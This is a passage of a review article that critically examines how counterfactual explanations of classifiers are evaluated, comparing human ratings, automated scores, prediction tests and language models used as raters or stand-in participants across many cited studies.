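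Each method generated up to five versions of a sentence. The researchers kept the version to which the classifier assigned the new label most confidently, or a random version if none received that label. Native English speakers from Britain and the United States then rated the fluency of the edits to 100 sentences, without knowing the labels. Each sentence had three edits, and each edit received five ratings, for a total of 1,500 ratings.

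Dobiczek recruited nine employees of three central banks, who did know the labels, to rate both fluency and plausibility. Each rated the edits to just three sentences, and only five sentences, with 15 edits between them, received the full five ratings. The table also shows the public's ratings of those 15 edits.

| | Polyjuice | PPLM | RELITC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits that got the new label | 34% | 51% | 74% |
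| Perplexity | 91 | 37 | 101 |
| Edit distance | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.14 |
| Fluency, public, 100 sentences | 3.40 | 2.86 | 3.43 |
| Fluency, public, 5 sentences | 3.44 | 2.48 | 3.96 |
| Fluency, experts, 5 sentences | 3.45 | 2.26 | 3.90 |
| Plausibility, experts, 5 sentences | 2.45 | 1.83 | 2.12 |

PPLM had by far the best perplexity, but both groups rated it worst for fluency. Ranking the three methods by perplexity gives the opposite order to the public's fluency ratings.

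The experts' fluency ratings were close to the public's, and Dobiczek and colleagues conclude that lay ratings of fluency can be reliable even for specialist texts. This is plausible because their definition of fluency mostly concerns grammar, spelling and complete sentences, which people can judge without knowing about monetary policy.

### Why perplexity missed what readers disliked

PPLM generates text up to a fixed length, so it often stops in the middle of a sentence. Perplexity averages over the words that are present, so a sentence that breaks off can still score well if those words are predictable. Readers notice that the end is missing, and the definition they were given required them to mark it down. The same applies to a change of subject. One poor edit from the survey turned a sentence about congressional support for inflation targeting into one about the president's executive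 orders and broke off after "during his first 100", although each word follows naturally from the previous ones.

PPLM also had an advantage in this comparison because it generates text with GPT-2, and the researchers computed perplexity with a version of GPT-2. They recomputed it with a model from a different family and with a GPT-2 trained further on financial texts. PPLM still had the lowest perplexity by a wide margin, so the shared model does not explain the result.

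Dobiczek and colleagues also compared the automated scores with people's ratings text by text. A correlation of −1 or 1 would mean that the ratings followed the score perfectly, and 0 that the two were unrelated. A good fluency score based on perplexity or edit distance should correlate strongly and negatively with the ratings, because lower values are supposed to be better.

| Correlation with | Fluency, public | Fluency, experts | Plausibility, experts |
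|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | −0.06 | 0.12 | 0.32 |
| Edit distance | −0.21 | −0.56 | −0.12 |
| Computed implausibility | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.28 |

Across the 300 texts that the public rated, perplexity had a correlation of −0.06 with fluency ratings, and the true correlation is unlikely to be stronger than about −0.17. Perplexity was therefore nearly useless for predicting which of these texts people would find fluent. The correlation between edit distance and the ratings is very unlikely to be due to chance, but edit distance accounts for only about 4% of their variation.

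Much of that small correlation probably comes from differences between the three methods. PPLM changed the most and wrote the least fluent text, which is enough to produce a negative correlation overall. Within each method, Dobiczek found correlations of only −0.03 for Polyjuice, −0.06 for PPLM and −0.11 for RELITC, none distinguishable from zero. (The thesis introduces these figures as correlations with perplexity, but the surrounding discussion is about edit distance.) Dobiczek concludes that edit distance is suitable for comparing methods, but less so for comparing texts by the same method. The evidence that it is suitable for comparing methods comes from only three of them, and two rankings of three items agree by chance one time in six.

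The correlations in the experts' columns are much less certain. With 15 texts, a correlation has to exceed roughly 0.5 in size to be distinguishable from chance, and only the one between edit distance and fluency does. Computed implausibility, in the last row, is Altmeyer and colleagues' distance from real examples, measured here on the classifier's internal representations. It should have fallen as the experts' plausibility ratings rose, but it tended to rise with them.

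### Why the experts preferred Polyjuice

RELITC flipped more than twice as many labels as Polyjuice and wrote more fluent text on the experts' five sentences, yet the experts found Polyjuice's edits more plausible. Their written comments may explain this, as they objected that RELITC used technical terms wrongly or made the message vague. For example, RELITC changed a sentence about the expansion in economic activity still being robust into a supposedly dovish version in which "the impact of the response" was still robust. An expert said the vagueness made it hard to extract any signal. Three comments said that a RELITC edit might have moved the sentence towards the wrong label.

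Polyjuice used fewer technical terms, so it had fewer chances to misuse them. Dobiczek and colleagues suggest that methods avoiding technical terms might be preferable in specialist fields.

The comments on Polyjuice suggest a less favorable explanation. More than half said that its changes were irrelevant, for example that the tone of the sentence had not changed at all. A genuine central bank sentence that has barely been altered still resembles one, so it meets the first condition for plausibility even if it fails the second, which is to express the new sentiment. A rater who has to combine both judgments in one number may choose a middling score. RELITC's more extensive edits risked failing both conditions. Asking raters about realism and sentiment separately would have shown whether this happened.

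The difference may also be due to chance. Polyjuice's lead is 0.33 points, and the standard deviations across the five sentences were 0.7 for Polyjuice and 0.3 for RELITC. Treating the two sets as independent samples gives a standard error of about 0.34 for the difference, so a gap this large would not be unusual if the methods were equally plausible. The five sentences were also not typical. The public rated RELITC's fluency 3.96 on them but 3.43 on all 100 sentences, where it was practically tied with Polyjuice. It is safer to conclude that the experts found none of the methods satisfactory, since all three averaged below 3, the rating the survey described as "sufficient".

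### Seven scores and 167 raters

Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, tested more scores with many more ratings per explanation. Their counterfactuals were table rows instead of texts. The classifiers predicted whether a mushroom was poisonous, which of seven obesity categories a person was in, and whether a patient had heart disease. Each explanation showed the original row beside the altered one and highlighted the changes.

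Liedeker and colleagues selected 85 counterfactuals, and 167 people rated 12 each, so each counterfactual received about 24 sets of ratings. Participants said whether the predicted class was accurate and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, sufficiently detailed and satisfying. One underlying factor accounted for 74% of the variation in the answers. People seem to have based all five answers on a general impression, so the researchers also averaged them into a single quality rating.

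They compared the ratings with seven computed scores:

- the number of features changed
- the total size of the changes
- the distance from the nearest training examples
- how independent the changed features are of one another
- how confidently the classifier and a second, separately trained one both predict the new class
- how much closer the counterfactual is to examples of its new class than to examples of any other class, known as the trust score
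- how far the changes cover the features that SHAP rates as most important to the classifier

Across all 85 counterfactuals, only the trust score correlated noticeably with the overall quality rating, at 0.31. The correlations for the other six scores were all below 0.1 in absolute value. Some correlations were larger within single datasets, ranging from −0.38 to −0.64 for several scores on mushrooms and from 0.37 to 0.52 for several on obesity. No score correlated significantly with the ratings for heart disease.

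It is unclear how to read the signs of the correlations. Participants answered on a scale from 1 for "definitely yes" to 4 for "definitely no", so a low number is a good rating. Liedeker and colleagues do not mention reversing the scale before they computed the correlations. They interpret the negative correlations for mushrooms as a preference for fewer and smaller changes, which is correct only if they reversed the scale. Otherwise, people preferred more and larger changes. The average ratings seem to be on the original scale, where the average of 1.87 for understandability means that most people understood the explanations. On a reversed scale, it would mean that most people could not follow simple tables with the changes highlighted.

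The score for the independence of the changed features correlated negatively with ratings for mushrooms and positively for obesity. Whichever way the scale ran, explanations with a high score tended to be more popular in one dataset and less popular in the other. Using such a score to predict people's opinions on a new dataset would therefore require collecting some ratings there first.

Liedeker and colleagues tested whether combinations of the seven scores could predict people's ratings where single scores failed. They tried all 127 possible combinations with five kinds of prediction model and measured success by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average rating, and negative for worse ones. The average R² was −1.25 for linear models and −0.47 for random forests, the best of the five. In the example they describe in detail, satisfaction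 with the heart disease explanations, the best combination used three scores and reached an R² of 0.33. Adding more scores made the predictions worse.

These figures probably understate how closely the scores and ratings are related. Each dataset had only 25 or 30 rated counterfactuals, so a model learned from 20 to 24 of them and predicted the rest. A model using up to seven scores can easily overfit so small a sample, which produces negative values even when a moderate relationship exists. The researchers calculate that they could reliably detect only strong relationships, with an R² of 0.40 or more. On the other hand, the 0.33 is the best of many attempts, so it probably overstates how well the scores predict ratings. The experiment is good evidence that no combination of these scores comes close to replacing raters, but it does not rule out a moderate relationship. All the counterfactuals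 also came from a single method and had flipped the label, so the results cannot show whether people prefer explanations that flip it.

### What goes with satisfaction

Computed scores may predict satisfaction badly because they measure the wrong qualities. Domnich, Välja and colleagues collected ratings that help identify the right ones. Their dataset, CounterEval, contains 30 short scenarios that 206 people rated on eight criteria. The rating task took 42 minutes on average, and the researchers excluded ten respondents whose answers looked careless. Many scenarios came from counterfactual methods applied to data on income and diabetes. The researchers altered some of them so that the set included bad explanations, such as advice to change one's age, as well as good ones.

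In one scenario, a 31-year-old divorced woman who left education after high school works 20 hours a week for a below-average salary. To earn more than average, she must get a bachelor's degree. Respondents rated each scenario for satisfaction, meaning how well it explained the way to a different outcome. They also rated its feasibility, consistency, completeness, understandability, fairness and complexity, and their trust that the changes would have the desired effect.

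Domnich, Veski and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities*, used the other seven ratings to predict satisfaction, which was rated from 1 to 6. Feasibility and trust were the strongest predictors. With the other ratings held constant, a one-point increase in either was associated with an increase of about 0.36 points in satisfaction. Completeness came next at 0.17, and fairness added almost nothing. All seven ratings together explained 76% of the variation in satisfaction, and the five other than feasibility and trust explained 58%.

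This result is not comparable with the much weaker results from computed scores, because here the same person gave both the satisfaction rating and the ratings that predicted it. Someone who is in a generous mood, or who has a good first impression of a scenario, tends to give high ratings throughout. The questions about trust and satisfaction also overlap, since someone who doubts that an explanation's advice would work would find it hard to say that it shows how to reach an outcome. The analysis shows which opinions go together, but not which features of an explanation cause them.

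Domnich, Veski and colleagues also tested six characteristics of the people who rated the scenarios, and report that two of them, a medical background and experience of machine learning, were associated with different ratings (p = 0.016 and 0.030). Neither result would pass the usual correction for six comparisons, so the effect of people's backgrounds needs another study.

Feasibility probably matters less when explaining a text classifier than when advising someone who wants a loan or a higher salary and could act on the advice. A person who wants to know why a classifier labelled a review negative is not looking for advice, so it makes little sense to ask whether "replace 'sequel' with 'film'" is realistic. Completeness applies more readily to text classifiers. The ratings suggest that people are more satisfied when an explanation seems to account fully for the outcome, so a one-word edit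 such as A may seem insufficient to them even when it is enough to change the label.

### Language models as raters

Collecting ratings from people is slow and expensive, so several groups have tried using language models instead. Domnich, Välja and colleagues averaged the CounterEval ratings for each scenario and criterion, sorted the averages into low, medium and high, and asked language models to predict the category. Without training on the ratings, GPT-4 was right 63% of the time, against 33% for random guessing. After training on 80% of the data, two versions of Llama 3 reached 85%.

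The test that produced the 85% was easy because ratings on most criteria rise and fall together. A model might train on a scenario's satisfaction and trust ratings and then have to predict its feasibility rating. In a stricter test, the researchers kept six whole scenarios out of the training data, and the best model still reached 81%, although its accuracy varied greatly between criteria.

| Accuracy on unseen scenarios | Before training | After training |
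|---|---|---|
| Understandability | 92% | 100% |
| Fairness | 67% | 100% |
| Satisfaction | 50% | 88% |
| Consistency | 83% | 88% |
| Complexity | 42% | 83% |
| Completeness | 33% | 75% |
| Feasibility | 54% | 67% |
| Trust | 50% | 50% |

The perfect score for understandability means little, because the researchers wrote every scenario to be understandable and none had an average rating below 3.9 out of 6. The score for trust did not improve. The model was weakest on trust and feasibility, the two criteria most closely associated with satisfaction, but it predicted satisfaction well. It may have learned to recognise scenarios that people like without learning to assess whether the advice would work. This is only a guess, because there were just six scenarios per criterion.

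In CEval, by Nguyen and colleagues, GPT-3.5 rated LLaMA-2's text above that of human editors. Mistral-7B, a small open model from another company, did the same when the grading was repeated on film reviews. Averaged over grammar, cohesiveness and fluency, it gave LLaMA-2's edits 4.58 out of 5, the experts' edits 4.49 and the crowd workers' edits 4.50. The differences are small, and LLaMA-2 may have written cleaner English than the people did. But language models may also give higher scores to the kind of text that language models write, and a second language model could share that bias.

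Nguyen and colleagues consider Mistral a valid alternative to GPT-3.5, largely because the two ranked the methods in nearly the same order. This agreement shows that one model can replace the other, but not that either can replace human raters, because the study did not ask people to grade the texts. Nguyen and colleagues also confirmed that Mistral gave higher marks to SNLI pairs in which the first sentence implies the second than to pairs in which the two contradict each other. They had predicted this for both fluency and cohesiveness. But two contradictory sentences can be perfectly fluent, so the result may equally show that Mistral's marks for one quality were influenced by another, as a human rater's can be when the definition is vague.

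Even with stronger models, it remains unsettled how well automated ratings match people's. In *XAI-ARENA*, Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 rate explanations of classifiers and other prediction models on eight criteria, from the point of view of a developer, a data scientist, a manager or an ordinary user. The explanations covered tabular data and included counterfactuals from a method called DiCE, which GPT-5.4 rated the clearest and most helpful for deciding what to do next.

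To check GPT-5.4's ratings, 48 people rated six explanations from a single case about customers leaving a phone company. The comparison used the four explanations that contained only text, two from DiCE and two from SHAP. Across these four explanations and eight criteria, the 32 pairs of average ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69. Differences between the criteria could produce much of this correlation. If GPT-5.4 and the participants both rated all four explanations high for clarity and low for information about the model's inner workings, their ratings would correlate well even if they rated different explanations best.

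Anyone using GPT-5.4's scores to choose between explanations needs them to agree with people's ratings within each criterion. These correlations ranged from a perfect 1 for simplicity and transparency to −0.89 for actionability (how much an explanation helps with the next step), where people ranked the four explanations in almost the opposite order to GPT-5.4. Each correlation is based on only four explanations, so neither the perfect agreement nor the reversal is reliable. Still, the human ratings don't support DiCE's high marks for actionability.

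In *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning Explanations?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o and a Mistral model with people as judges of explanations for a classifier that distinguishes two kinds of iris. The judges rated each explanation and used it to predict the label. The researchers conclude that language models are effective at giving subjective ratings but not yet ready to replace human judges.

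### What a high rating shows

GPT-5.4 also rated how closely each explanation reflected the model's real reasoning. It could not run the model, but the prompt named the explanation method and the type of model. SHAP received the highest ratings, and the choice of method accounted for about 87% of the variation in ratings. GPT-5.4 may have been repeating claims about SHAP from its training data. Its ratings had almost no correlation (−0.13) with a direct test, which removes the features that an explanation ranks highest and measures how much the prediction changes. They correlated strongly with how stable the explanations were under small changes to the input, but a stable explanation can still misrepresent the model's reasoning.

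Human raters have the same difficulty. The respondents who considered whether a degree would raise the woman's salary had to rely on what they knew about education and pay, because the scenario did not describe how a classifier uses either. In the central bank survey, each edit appeared under a heading such as "Dovish Counterfactual", whatever label the classifier had given it. Across the whole test set, the classifier gave only 34% of Polyjuice's edits the requested label. The experts could not tell which edits got that label, so their preference for Polyjuice could not depend on whether its edits did.

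The toy classifier shows how little such ratings can reveal. Suppose someone swaps two of its weights, so that "dull" counts −3 and "sequel" −1. "A dull sequel" still scores −2, which is negative. But edit A, "a dull film", now scores −1 and no longer flips the label, while edit B, "a gripping sequel", scores +1.5 and does, so the correct one-word explanation changes from A to B. People who rate the three edits without seeing the classifier's labels would give the same ratings before and after the swap.

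A high rating is therefore evidence about both the text and what its readers expect. Such ratings are useful because people learn little from a sentence they cannot follow.

A low rating is harder to interpret. The central bank classifier mislabels about 29% of sentences. When the classifier gives an edited sentence the new label but economists see no change in tone, the edit may be bad, or it may have exposed one of the classifier's mistakes. Dobiczek suggests such cases may show that the classifier is not well suited to its task. If so, selecting methods by their plausibility ratings would favour those that reveal fewer of its mistakes.

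Researchers could show raters more of the classifier's behaviour before asking them to judge an explanation. With that knowledge, researchers can instead ask people to predict the classifier's next label, which they can check for correctness, unlike a rating.

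## Tests of what people can do with counterfactuals

Some tests measure whether people predict a classifier's labels better after seeing explanations. People who improve have probably learned something true about the classifier, whatever they think of the explanations. Other tests score people on a practical task, such as moderating tweets, where an explanation could help or hinder them.

### Forward and counterfactual simulation

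Doshi-Velez and Kim's two prediction tasks were forward simulation (predicting the model's output for an input) and counterfactual simulation (working out how a change to the input affects the output). In their forward simulation, people see an explanation of the same input they are tested on, which often reveals the answer. If there are only two labels, anyone who learns that an edit changed a review's label to positive can infer that the original label was negative. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, therefore explained one set of inputs and tested people on another. They also simplified counterfactual simulation by showing people a ready-made change and asking which label the model would give, rather than asking them to invent a change that would alter the label.

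In counterfactual simulation, the edited text is the test question rather than the explanation. The explanation can be of any kind, including another edited text. With the toy classifier, for example, edit A ("a dull film") could be the explanation and edit B ("a gripping sequel") the test question.

A high score after seeing explanations proves little by itself, because people can often predict a good classifier just by judging the text. A competent reader would predict Ross and colleagues' film-review classifier about 96% of the time with no explanation at all. Hase and Bansal therefore tested the same people before and after they saw explanations:

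gain = accuracy with explanations − accuracy without explanations

They also chose the inputs so that the classifier was right about half of them. Someone who always gives the gold label then scores 50%. In counterfactual simulation, half of the edits changed the classifier's label, so always answering "no change" also scores 50%.

### Which explanations helped on text and on tables

Hase and Bansal trained one classifier on short extracts from film reviews and another that used census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They tested 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. Some took a second test with a different dataset and explanation method, for a total of 39 tests and 2,166 answers.

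In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the classifier's labels and predicted its labels for 16 or 32 new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the same new inputs again. Each student saw one of five kinds of explanation:

- LIME approximates the classifier's behaviour around one input with a simple weighted sum, and lists the features with the most influence.
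- Anchor gives a rule, such as the presence of a certain word, under which the label very probably stays the same.
- Prototype uses a specially built classifier that compares each input with typical training examples, and shows the most similar one.
- Decision Boundary is a counterfactual explanation. It shows an edited input with a different label, and the classifier's score after each step of the edit.
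- The composite explanation combines the other four.

The table shows the gains in percentage points. The p-value in brackets is the probability of a change at least this large if the explanations had no effect. The first two columns combine forward and counterfactual simulation, and the last combines the two datasets.

| Explanation | Film reviews | Income records | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
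| LIME | 1.0 (0.83) | 11.3 (0.01) | 5.3 (0.31) |
| Anchor | 1.7 (0.70) | 5.0 (0.23) | 5.7 (0.14) |
| Prototype | 3.7 (0.42) | 1.7 (0.71) | 9.5 (0.03) |
| Decision Boundary | no clear change (0.76) | 5.3 (0.27) | 2.5 (0.67) |
| Composite | 3.8 (0.49) | 0.3 (0.95) | 7.4 (0.12) |

No explanation clearly helped people predict the film-review classifier. LIME helped with income records, and Prototype helped with counterfactual simulation. Both results are uncertain because Hase and Bansal calculated 20 p-values by grouping the same answers in two ways, and about one in 20 would fall below 0.05 by chance.

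Practice may also explain some of the gains. By the second test, the students had already seen every question, and in the forward test they had also studied the examples twice. No group repeated the test without explanations, so some improvement might have occurred without them. This makes the lack of clear gains on text more striking, although the samples were too small to rule out moderate gains.

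The result for Decision Boundary is weak evidence about better counterfactuals, because the method found its edits by swapping words at random. In one test question, the classifier labelled the original review, "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events", positive. The students had to predict the label of an edited version, "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events". The counterfactual explanation was a third version, "A sappy film, simple in link but unique with human events", which the classifier labelled negative. This seems to give a reader little help in predicting the label of the second version. The classifier labelled that version negative too, but only 7 of 13 answers were correct after the students had seen explanations of various kinds.

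Hase and Bansal also asked the students to rate, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed the reasons for the classifier's decision. LIME and the composite received the highest ratings on both datasets, but the composite did not clearly improve the students' predictions on either. Across 640 answers on film reviews and 515 on income records, Hase and Bansal found no evidence that students predicted more accurately when they rated an explanation more highly, though they note that this does not prove there is no relationship. The result is still a reason not to replace a prediction test with ratings.

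### Polyjuice: when wrong predictions count as success

Wu and colleagues also asked people to predict a classifier's output, to test whether the surprising edits that Polyjuice selects add anything to what people had already learned from SHAP scores. They hoped for wrong predictions, which would suggest that the edits did add something.

In the Polyjuice study, 13 graduate students with experience of model explanation studied a classifier that decides whether two questions have the same meaning. In each round, a student saw a pair of questions, the classifier's label and the SHAP scores. The student wrote up to ten edits, six on average, and saw how the classifier labelled them. The student then predicted how the classifier would label six new edits. Two were Polyjuice edits selected as surprising by its selection rule, two were random Polyjuice edits, and two came from other graduate students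 who had looked for surprising edits by hand.

The students got 45% (±6 percentage points) of the surprising Polyjuice edits wrong. Guessing would give an error rate of 50%, so they did little or no better than chance. They made more errors on these edits than on the other two kinds, and Wu and colleagues counted this in Polyjuice's favour, because people learn something new when they see a label they could not predict. Nonsensical edits could also have caused many errors, but an independent rater judged that 95% of the surprising Polyjuice edits were probably written by a native speaker, compared with 85% of the handmade ones.

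In a test of simulatability, people see the explanation before they make their predictions, so the same errors would count against the explanation. Wu and colleagues' students had seen SHAP scores and the labels of their own edits, and the Polyjuice edits were the test questions. Their errors therefore show the limits of the SHAP scores and their own edits. Madsen and colleagues call the experiment human-grounded, which is correct in that people did a simplified task, but it did not test whether Polyjuice's edits help people predict the classifier's output.

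New information is not always useful for prediction. A classifier might label a few isolated texts strangely, and each label would surprise people without helping them predict the next one. Wu and colleagues could have tested this by showing some students the surprising edits with their labels and others random edits with theirs, then asking both groups to predict the labels of further edits. The high error rate is also partly a result of Polyjuice's selection rule, which picks edits that contradict the SHAP scores the students were shown.

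The experiment offers some evidence about counterfactuals as explanations, because the students' own edits came with labels. When one student replaced "help" with "play with" in the question about helping a friend with depression, the classifier no longer labelled the two questions as duplicates. The student wrongly generalized from this counterfactual, assuming that replacing "help" with "find" would also change the label. The students also explored a narrow range of edits, as 84% of them changed words with SHAP scores in the top 15%. The experiment suggests that seeing labels for a few self-chosen edits can leave large gaps in a user's understanding of the classifier.

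### Moderating tweets with hand-written counterfactuals

An explanation can also help people decide whether to accept a classifier's label. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Conceptualization of "Fair Explanation"*, tested this with tweets about Asian people and COVID-19. Social media companies often use a classifier to flag tweets that may be hateful, then have a human moderator make the final decision. The researchers recruited 283 people online to act as moderators, about half of them Asian.

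Everyone saw the same 12 tweets, all of which a classifier had flagged as hateful. According to the gold labels, six were hateful and six were not. One group saw only the tweets. The second also saw saliency maps, which highlighted the words that LIME rated most important to the classifier. The third saw each tweet with a counterfactual, an edited version that the classifier no longer flagged as hateful.

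The researchers had planned to generate the counterfactuals automatically, but Polyjuice's edits distorted the tweets or made no sense, and ChatGPT's kept little of the original context. They instead wrote two edits of each tweet by hand and used the one that changed the classifier's label, or the smaller one if both did. They dropped a thirteenth tweet because neither edit changed its label. The study therefore tested better-written counterfactuals than the generators of the time could produce, but with only two candidates per tweet, the chosen edit may not have been close to the smallest possible.

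#### Accuracy

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues report that people judged the tweets more accurately with saliency maps than with counterfactuals (p = 0.022), but the figures in the preprint are inconsistent. Average accuracy was 47.6% with saliency maps and 46.5% with counterfactuals, with standard deviations of about 10.6 points. Dividing the difference by the standard deviation gives an effect size of 0.10, not the stated 0.34. With an effect of 0.10 and about 190 people across the two groups, p would be roughly 0.5, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

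One of the averages is probably a misprint, since the stated effect size and p-value do agree with each other. Even an effect of 0.34 would be only about 3.6 percentage points, or less than half a tweet out of 12.

A larger problem is that both averages are below 50%, the score people would get by tossing a coin. The gold labels came from two undergraduates, and the researchers had picked the flagged tweets that the classifier was least confident about. Many participants may have disagreed with the gold labels on these borderline cases, so the accuracy scores are weak evidence about which explanation leads to better moderation.

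#### Discomfort and stereotypes

Participants rated six negative feelings, such as sadness and anger, on five-point scales before and after the task. The total of these ratings rose by 3.4 points on average with no explanation and by 1.7 with saliency maps (p = 0.033). Nguyen, Xu and colleagues suggest that highlighting lets people look at a few words without taking in the whole insult. They report no similar benefit from counterfactuals, which give people a second version of the tweet to read. In the counterfactual group, discomfort rose by 4.1 points among Asian participants and by 1.7 among the others (p = 0.045).

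The researchers also looked for stereotype activation, an increase in people's agreement with biased statements after exposure to biased material. Participants rated three statements before the task and paraphrases of them afterwards, on five-point scales:

stereotype activation = ⅓ Σ max(0, agreement after − agreement before)

The average was 0.19 with counterfactuals and 0.10 with no explanation (p = 0.023).

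This measure ignores decreases in agreement, so people whose answers vary at random still get a positive score. Counterfactuals could therefore raise the average by making people confused and less consistent, without changing their attitudes. Two of the three statements were about the Chinese Communist Party, for example that it should apologise to the world, so agreement may reflect views of the Chinese government more than prejudice against Asian people. With five measures and three groups to compare, some results with p-values between 0.02 and 0.05 are likely due to chance.

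#### The edited tweet that was still hateful

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues give an example of how a counterfactual could do harm. One tweet called Chinese people cowards and losers and ended with the hashtag "#ChineseVirus". The edited version removed only the hashtag, and the classifier no longer labelled the tweet hateful, although it still contained all the insults. Participants may have concluded that the rest of the text was acceptable. The researchers did not test this explanation, for instance by comparing people who saw such edits with people who saw edits that removed the insults.

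Like edit A, this edit changes only the predicted label, and it correctly shows that the classifier's decision on this tweet depended on the hashtag. A developer could use it to find and fix a serious flaw. A moderator, who has to decide whether a tweet is hateful, learns from it only that the classifier is unreliable on this point. Unless someone explains that an edit shows the classifier's prediction and not the correct label, the moderator may mistake one for the other. Accurate counterfactuals can therefore be unhelpful or even harmful for tasks other than understanding the classifier.

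### Learning from the closest counterfactual

Researchers often require counterfactuals to be realistic because they assume people will learn more from realistic ones. *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2022) tests this assumption with an online game in which players look after a zoo of aliens. The game involves no text to classify, but it allows a direct comparison between close and realistic counterfactuals.

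Players start with ten aliens and feed them a mixture of five plants, with up to six leaves of each. A model predicts how fast the pack will grow or shrink on that diet. The pack grows faster with more of plant 2, but only if the diet also has one or two leaves of plant 4 or at least four leaves of plant 5. Players do not know this rule. After every second round, they see a counterfactual, a diet that would have led to a better result than their recent choices.

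One group saw the closest such diet, the one that changed the player's choice least. The other saw a "plausible" diet, which had to match a record in the model's training data. Kuhl and colleagues expected plausible counterfactuals to teach players more because they would give a more accurate impression of the data.

Instead, among the 74 players in the final analysis, those who saw the closest counterfactuals had built up larger packs by the end of the 12 rounds than those who saw the plausible ones. The difference was 0.69 standard deviations in round 11 and 1.10 in round 12. The two groups rated their counterfactuals about equally helpful, at 3.70 on average for the closest and 3.64 for the plausible ones. As in Hase and Bansal's study, the ratings were not a guide to which explanations worked better.

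Kuhl and colleagues suggest that small changes are easier to take in and may also seem more plausible, because people tend to find an imagined event more believable when it resembles what actually happened. The game was set in an invented world, so players had no reason to find the training data more realistic than anything else.

It is less clear that the closest counterfactuals helped players understand the model. Players were asked afterwards which of the five plants mattered. The plausible group classified 3.2 plants correctly on average and the closest group 2.9, a difference that could be due to chance. Guessing would give 2.5, and only the plausible group did significantly better. A player can build up a large pack by following the suggested small adjustments, without working out the rule.

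The size of the difference may also depend on a few players. Each round multiplies the previous pack, so someone who finds a good diet early can end with a far larger pack than someone who finds it two rounds later. The researchers excluded 16 of 50 players from the plausible group but 10 of 50 from the closest group, mostly for careless answers, so the players left in the two groups may have differed in other ways.

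For text, the comparison would be between edits such as A and C. If the training data contained "a gripping film" but not "a dull film", edit C would be the plausible counterfactual of "a dull sequel" in Kuhl and colleagues' sense, and edit A would be the closest. Their result gives some support to edit A. But readers of film reviews, unlike the players, already have strong ideas about which words matter. They might dismiss edit A as a mistake, or they might learn more from it because it contradicts their expectations. Finding out would require an experiment with real reviews.

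### Language models in place of participants

Prediction tests take time and money, so researchers have begun to replace the human participants with language models. These studies usually use the counterfactual as the test question and something else, such as a written justification or a list of important words, as the explanation. Their results are therefore about the testing method and don't show how useful counterfactual examples are as explanations.

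#### Follow-up questions for GPT-4

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, asked whether people could use a language model's explanation of one answer to predict its answers to related questions. For example, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca and explained that people there rarely eat pork. A reader would expect the same answer about pork belly, but GPT-4 answered that pork belly is not hard to find.

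They measured precision, the share of such follow-up questions for which the model's answer matches what people infer from the explanation:

precision = matching answers / follow-up questions that the explanation settles

On factual yes-or-no questions, precision averaged about 80% across GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Chen and colleagues did not test people without the explanations, so it is unclear how much the explanations contributed to the 80%. Precision was almost uncorrelated (about 0.02) with how plausible people found an explanation, although different people's plausibility ratings correlated at almost 0.4. This agrees with Hase and Bansal's finding that ratings do not predict usefulness.

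Chen and colleagues also had GPT-4 take the participants' place. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On the factual questions, kappa was 0.49 between GPT-4 and people and 0.50 between pairs of people. On a second task, predicting which of two replies a model would prefer, the figures were 0.30 and 0.27. They concluded that GPT-4 could approximate human participants. This is reasonable for the factual questions, but on the second task people hardly agreed with each other, so GPT-4's matching that level of agreement is weak evidence that it can replace them.

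#### Large gains for language models, small gains for people

Hong and Roth (January 2026) added the missing comparison in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* They asked 28 participants to predict GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions, first without an explanation and then with GPT-4's explanation of its original answer. The study used 50 original questions, each with seven follow-ups.

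| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| People's accuracy | 61.4% | 63.4% |
| People's confidence (1 to 5) | 3.21 | 4.38 |

The gain in accuracy was about 15 correct answers in 700, which could be due to chance. Confidence rose much more. Hong and Roth describe cases where a participant first predicted correctly, then switched to a wrong answer because of a convincing but irrelevant detail in the explanation. People who feel surer without being more accurate may trust a model more than they should.

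Language models taking the same kind of test seemed to benefit far more. With explanations, a weaker model's accuracy rose by about 31 percentage points and a stronger model's by about 15. Some of this gain may come from a difference in the task. The language models could decline to answer, and a refusal counted as an error, so an explanation could raise their scores just by leading them to answer more often. Refusals are probably why the weaker model, before it saw explanations, was right only 40.5% of the time on one kind of yes-or-no question, which is worse than guessing.

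The language model's predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. A researcher who relied on the language models alone would have concluded that GPT-4's explanations were very useful, but they hardly helped people.

The wording of the test questions also affects the result. When the follow-up question changed an assumption behind the original, people predicted GPT-4's answer correctly only 36% of the time without an explanation and 40% with one. When it replaced a word such as "all" with "some", they were right 82% of the time without an explanation, which left little room for improvement. The same explanations could therefore look more or less useful in a study that used only one kind of question.

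#### Predicting the model or solving the task

A language model can also do well on such tests by solving the task itself. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) used GPT-5-mini to predict how three smaller models would answer questions about a passage. Showing it the smaller models' step-by-step reasoning helped most, raising the share of exactly correct predictions by 18 to 24 percentage points. Showing it the sentence that had most influenced the answer added 10 to 17 points. When another language model rewrote the most influential evidence as fluent prose, that added only about 2 points, so fluent wording did not make up for missing information.

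Much of the gain from step-by-step reasoning remained when a different model wrote the reasoning. Llama's reasoning improved GPT-5-mini's predictions of the other two models by 18.2 points on average, compared with 20.3 points for those models' own reasoning. Llama's reasoning could not show how the other models reached their answers, so it must have helped mainly by making the correct answer, or a common mistake, easier to find.

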